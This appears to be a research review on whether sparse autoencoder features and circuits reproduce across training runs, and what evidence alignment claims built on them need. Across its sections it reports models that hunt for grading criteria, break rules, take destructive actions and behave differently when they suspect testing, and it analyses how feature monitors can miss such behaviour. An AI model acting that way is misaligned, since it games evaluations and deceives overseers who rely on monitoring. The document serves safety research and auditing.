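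The results on language models were less encouraging. On Gemma-2-2B, the early features of ordered SAEs were more stable than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later ones were less stable, and average stability across all 4,096 features was lower. Reconstruction was slightly worse and training took more compute. Wang and colleagues describe the method as shrinking the set of possible solutions, which seems to help mainly with the earliest features.

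They also trained pairs of ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M with the same seed but different collections of text, and the average similarity over the whole dictionary reached 0.8. They suspect that the later features had barely moved from their initial values, which both runs shared, so the high similarity may partly reflect how little training changed those features.

### Training SAEs to agree

The most direct approach is to make agreement part of the training. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, train several SAEs side by side and add a penalty of

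α(1 − average best-match similarity),

where the average covers every pair of SAEs and α sets the strength of the penalty. They also restart any SAE that has too many inactive features early in training.

The idea rests on an experiment with 512 known features. The more closely a feature matched one in a second SAE, the more closely it tended to match a true feature, with a correlation of 0.63. But about 15 features per SAE in some runs, and about five in others, were reproducible errors, similar across the SAEs but unlike any true feature. With the restarts and the penalty, these errors disappeared and the SAEs recovered more of the true features, so on artificial data the method improved accuracy as well as agreement between runs.

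Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together on GPT-2 small, each with a different number of active features. The reconstruction error fell by 17.5 per cent with six active features (from 0.00160 to 0.00132) but rose by about 9 per cent with 30 (from 0.00105 to 0.00114). When the researchers put the reconstructions back into the model, its predictions were better than with ordinary SAEs in all five cases. However, the SAEs were trained on only 2 million tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues found that features can still change a good deal after 50 million.

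The method requires training at least one extra SAE at the same time as the first. Marks and colleagues didn't test whether it makes GPT-2 features more likely to reappear under a new seed. Agreement within a group wouldn't be evidence of this, because the penalty directly rewards it. A test would need to train two groups separately, from different seeds, and compare features between the groups.

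## What standard of reproducibility should alignment claims meet?

Anthropic already uses SAE features to look for signs of misalignment in its models, but researchers have not agreed on how reproducible such evidence should be. They have proposed several standards that measure different things, so a claim can meet one and fail another.

### How Anthropic uses features in safety assessments

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, describes the model's abilities and safety tests. Its alignment assessment includes an analysis of the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the network, then looked for features that matched a prepared list of concepts, including deception, awareness of being tested and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing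 the task as intended).

Anthropic used these features to screen transcripts from the model's training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation there reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude models grouped the flagged transcripts and removed uninteresting groups, such as those where the model was only reading about the concept. People then reviewed the most worrying groups. In one transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems found this way.

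The researchers also found that features for unsafe or forbidden actions were often active when the model broke rules or did something destructive. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model had some awareness that the action was unsafe. As a further check, they trained a version of the model to describe activations in words. These descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers give more weight to concepts that recur, especially at several positions in the text. But all the descriptions come from the same trained model, so a recurring concept could still be a repeated mistake.

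The card describes using one SAE and mentions no second training run. The error bars on its steering experiments show variation across scenarios, not across dictionaries.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the company's safety argument as a series of numbered claims. Claim 3 is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Of the four claims that support it, only Claim 3.4 relies on the alignment assessment. The others concern earlier models, adversarially designed training and the training processes Anthropic actually used. Evidence from features is therefore at most part of the support for one of these four claims.

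Anthropic's overall estimate seems to depend more on behaviour. When it released Claude Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low instead of very low, because of recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at low and again referred to the August report.

Anthropic has since begun to turn internal evidence into scores. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per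 cent for Opus 5.5. This comparison assumes the tools detect awareness equally well in both models. If they rely on a separate dictionary for each model, part of the seven-point gap could come from the dictionaries, and retraining them would show how much.

### A mean Jaccard index above 0.8

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if the mean Jaccard index across at least 100 bootstrap datasets is above 0.8. They describe this criterion as tentative and recommend reporting a caveat when a circuit doesn't meet it. They also want researchers to test other settings and disclose when a mechanism appears only under some of them.

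In their own bootstrap experiments, only one of the eight combinations of task and model passes, the agreement circuit with a single edge. Three pass on fresh datasets. The IOI circuit for Llama-3.2-1B fails on the bootstrap but passes on fresh datasets, so whether it counts as stable depends on the type of resampling.

The threshold is also much harder for small circuits to meet. Two six-edge circuits that differ in one edge score only 0.71, whereas two 200-edge circuits can differ in 22 edges and still pass. Even random selections can pass when there are few candidates, as with the MLPs that dominate component circuits in Gemma-2-2B.

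A high mean can also hide a second circuit. If 90 per cent of runs find one circuit and the other 10 per cent find another with no edges in common, the mean index is about 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which passes the threshold. This could happen in practice, because Méloux and colleagues found that the overlap scores for GPT-2 small sometimes formed several clusters. Researchers who use the threshold should therefore also report the spread of scores, the circuits' sizes and the overlap expected by chance.

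### Mahale's filing rule

Mahale's standard applies to the statement an analyst derives from a circuit, not to the circuit's edges. Mahale proposes it in response to the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation. Under Annex IV, this must cover, among other things, "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". Article 86 gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role. The passages Mahale quotes do not mention circuits, so a provider may be able to comply without using circuits. Mahale argues that if a provider does file an account based on a circuit, a second competent analyst should reach a compatible account.

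Under the rule in *Explanation Multiplicity*, the provider lists every specification that a competent analyst could defend, with a source for each choice. Published code then converts each resulting circuit into a statement. If N specifications produce a statement and the most common one appears n times, its share is

π* = n/N.

The provider can file that statement at tolerance α if π* ≥ 1 − α. Mahale chose tolerances of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 in advance, so even the loosest required at least 80 per cent agreement. The most common statement about IOI in GPT-2 small reached 41 per cent, and a much coarser version with only two possible statements reached 73 per cent.

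The rule is practical because regulators don't have to decide which analysis is correct. But 80 per cent is a weaker requirement than it seems. If 80 per cent of specifications give the same statement, two analysts who choose specifications at random will disagree 32 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on how the remaining 20 per cent are divided. Mahale's plan separately treated disagreement above 20 per cent as a sign of instability, so a statement could pass the filing rule and fail that test. If 95 per cent of specifications agreed, the two analysts would disagree about 10 per cent of the time.

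Uninformative statements can also pass a reproducibility test. Mahale generated random circuits for comparison, and those with 1,000 or more edges touched every component and always produced the same statement, so they would pass at any tolerance. The discovered circuits with at least 5,000 edges also all produced the same statement, so a provider that used only settings that produce such large circuits would have passed. These settings would not be hard to find, because the combination of patching method and corrupted prompts accounted for 79 per cent of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale).

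The share also leaves out specifications that find no circuit. More than half of Mahale's specifications produced no circuit that met the threshold. Counting these as failures to support the statement lowers its share from 41 to 20 per cent. Mahale requires providers to report how many specifications they discard, which at least makes the problem visible. It would also help to exclude circuits that cannot do the task and to report the share for random circuits of the same sizes.

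### Reporting stability without a pass mark

Barez and colleagues treat stability as one of five things to evaluate. The others are whether scores match causal effects, how much of the behaviour the explanation covers, whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific, and whether people can use the explanation. The survey recommends repeating an analysis with several seeds and reporting both the findings that recur and those that don't. It also proposes a measure of sensitivity to settings:

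(highest result − lowest result) / average result.

If three settings give circuits with a faithfulness of 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90, the sensitivity is 0.10/0.85, or about 0.12. That is low, but the three circuits could have no edges in common. Sensitivity calculated from a performance score is therefore weak evidence about circuit structure.

Another of the survey's measures tests whether a given component has the same effect on different paraphrases of a prompt. For one prompt, it equals

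m² / (m² + v),

where m is the mean effect across paraphrases and v is the variance. A standard deviation half as large as the mean gives a score of 0.8, and one equal to the mean gives 0.5. Because the measure starts from a component that someone has already chosen, it doesn't test whether another search would find it. The survey sets no pass mark for any of these measures and warns that thresholds may lack a theoretical basis.

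Song and colleagues want researchers to prioritize feature consistency and to break down consistency scores by how often features are active. They accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration but argue that safety verification requires measured consistency. They also expect consistent features to save effort, because researchers could reuse interpretations across dictionaries.

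PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary, so it is better for comparing training methods than for checking a particular feature. Features for dangerous behaviour may well be rare, and rare features tend to be the least consistent. A safety claim about one feature should therefore include how often that feature reappears across training runs.

### Matching the standard to the claim

A common auditing standard would make conflicting results easier to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for shared guidelines. Mahale describes an example from it, in which two papers reached opposite conclusions about the same behaviour and a third found both partly correct. But one pass mark for every claim would be too strict for some and too lenient for others.

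In *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should say exactly what they claim and which alternatives their evidence rules out. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they judged that roughly half could suggest more than the method had shown. They inferred each claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely.

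They also point out that different uses require different degrees of agreement between features. Editing one piece of knowledge may require recovering individual features. Steering may require only the subspace that related features span, and a yes-or-no classifier requires even less. The agreement needed to support an alignment claim likewise depends on how the features are used.

| Claim | What should recur | Most useful test |
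|---|---|---|
| "This component matters" | Its effect on the behaviour | Patch it on new prompts and compare it with random components |
| "This is the whole mechanism" | The same account under every defensible analysis | Run it alone, remove it and search for alternatives |
| "No such mechanism exists" | Failure to find it in repeated searches | Plant known mechanisms and count how many the search finds |
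| "This feature is a usable monitor" | Its error rates | Test it on held-out cases, including unfamiliar ones |

### "This component matters"

A single discovery run is enough to suggest a component, because researchers can then test it directly. They should use new prompts, because a high score can come from noise alone. If all 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small had no effect and their scores were independent noise, the highest score would still typically be about four standard errors above zero, but that edge's score on new prompts would probably be close to zero.

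A claim that one component matters allows others to matter too, so another search doesn't have to select the same one. The component's effect should recur, but it may depend on context. Anthropic found that features for forbidden actions made such actions more likely in some contexts and less likely in others. Averaging across contexts could hide both effects, so the claim should specify in which contexts the component matters.

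Repeated selection is weaker evidence than a direct test, and ten runs show less than one might expect. If a component appears in all ten, the lower 95 per cent confidence limit on its selection frequency is

0.05^(1/10) = 0.74.

A component with a true frequency of 0.74 would appear in all ten runs about 5 per cent of the time. To show that the frequency is above 0.9, you need the component to appear in 29 out of 29 runs, or in 45 out of 46. Even then, you have only shown that the method selects the component consistently, not that the component affects the behaviour.

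### "This is the whole mechanism"

The claim that a circuit is a complete mechanism needs much stronger evidence, because it implies that nothing important is missing and that no other account fits as well. Joshi and colleagues explain that patching can show a set of components is enough to change the behaviour but cannot rule out other routes. Barez and colleagues report that circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once. Most circuits would therefore not qualify as complete mechanisms, even if every run found the same one.

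Reruns for this claim have to vary the analysis settings as well as the prompts, because the settings caused most of the disagreement in Mahale's study. The filing rule is useful here if researchers apply it to the exact statement they want to make and only to circuits that perform the task.

One objection is that function matters more than structure, so researchers shouldn't reject an explanation just because the circuit's edges change. This is right for claims about an algorithm, if researchers compare the circuits' intermediate steps as well as their outputs.

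Structure matters again if someone wants to act on the circuit. Suppose a developer tries to remove a dangerous ability by deleting the circuit behind it. If the model has a second route that uses the same algorithm, the ability may survive. The developer needs to know about every route, so it would be an important warning if another analyst found a different circuit.

### "No such mechanism exists"

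Safety assessments often rely on not finding something. Anthropic's Claim 3.4, that unknown misalignment is unlikely given the alignment assessment, partly relies on this kind of evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the search was to find the mechanism if it was there.

Suppose a model has a feature for deception that appears in 30 per cent of dictionaries. A search of one dictionary will probably miss it. With n independent dictionaries, the chance that at least one contains it is

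1 − 0.7ⁿ.

If dictionaries are independent, a feature with a reappearance rate of 0.3 has a 66 per cent chance of appearing in at least one of three. It takes nine dictionaries to raise that chance above 95 per cent. A feature with a rate of 0.1 needs 29, and one with a rate of 0.05, the upper limit for features that Gerasimov and colleagues call unstable, needs 59.

The effect on a safety estimate can be large. Suppose an auditor initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has such a feature, and that the search never raises a false alarm. One clean dictionary lowers the estimate only to

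(0.1 × 0.7) / (0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9) = 7.2 per cent.

Nine clean dictionaries lower it to about 0.4 per cent.

These numbers hold only if the auditor recognises the feature whenever a dictionary contains it. If the auditor recognises it only half the time, the detection rate per dictionary falls from 30 to 15 per cent, and the number of dictionaries needed rises from 9 to 19. The auditor must also know the reappearance rate, which is impossible for a feature nobody has found. If all the auditor has is nine searches that found nothing, they can conclude only that the detection rate is probably below 28 per cent. The rate could be low because the feature is absent or because the method almost always misses it.

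More dictionaries won't help if every SAE misses the feature for the same reason, such as a sparsity limit that merges it with another concept. A better test is to train models with known hidden behaviours and give them to auditors who don't know what to look for. If the auditors found the behaviour in all ten models, the detection rate for behaviours like those would be above 74 per cent, by the same calculation as before. Behaviours that arise by accident could be harder to find than planted ones.

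### "This feature is a usable monitor"

A company that uses a feature as a monitor can keep the dictionary it has and measure, on held-out cases, how often the feature detects the behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm. If the feature works on those cases, the company can keep using it even if another group doesn't find it in a different dictionary.

It is hard to test how well a feature detects a rare behaviour. If a feature detects all of 20 known cases, its miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A feature that flags transcripts above the 99th percentile will also flag about 1 per cent of ordinary ones. If the behaviour occurs in one transcript out of 10,000, only about one flagged transcript in 100 will be a real case, even if the feature never misses. Anthropic's method therefore needs its filtering and human review to remove false alarms,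 though review cannot recover cases that the feature missed.

Some researchers would extend this approach to interpretability as a whole. According to Joshi and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues hold that methods should be judged by their results on well-chosen practical tasks, whether or not they reveal the model's true structure. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a task is informative only if it carries over to the situations that matter. They cite classifiers built on SAE features that failed when the type of input changed.

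Held-out tests are still the right standard for a monitor that will be used on inputs like those in the tests. They are weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested. By Anthropic's scoring, Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, and cheema objects that the system card contains little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. A monitor that works on audit transcripts might therefore miss the same behaviour in ordinary use.

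Reproducibility matters again when the company trains a new dictionary. A feature with a reappearance rate of 0.3 has a 70 per cent chance of being absent from the next one, even if the model hasn't changed. If the feature is absent, the company has to find and test a replacement. Barez and colleagues suggest that supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, may be more reliable when the target is a specific concept. The company should compare its feature with a supervised classifier before relying on the feature.

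### The cost of reruns and the errors they miss

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation could take too much computation to be practical for large-scale studies. Training nine dictionaries takes about nine times as much computation as training one, and covering several layers takes more. But only some claims require repeated training. Without training another dictionary, developers can use patching to confirm that a component matters and held-out cases to validate a monitor. They could reserve repeated training for claims that something is absent and for interpretations that influence a decision to release a model.

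For example, Anthropic's interpretation that the model's rule-breaking was partly knowing depends on what particular features represent. Training even two or three more SAEs on the same layer would show whether features with similar meanings are active in the same transcripts. The new features would not need to match the originals one for one, because the claim is about what the model represents, and several features together could capture that.

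Even if the new SAEs agree, the interpretation could be wrong. They might all have a feature that responds to text about security, which an auditor could mistake for awareness of wrongdoing. To test this, researchers could compare the feature's activity on transcripts where an action is allowed and transcripts where the same action is forbidden. If the feature is equally active in both, it is a poor sign of awareness, however many SAEs contain it. This comparison doesn't require the new SAEs, so it would be sensible to do it before training them.
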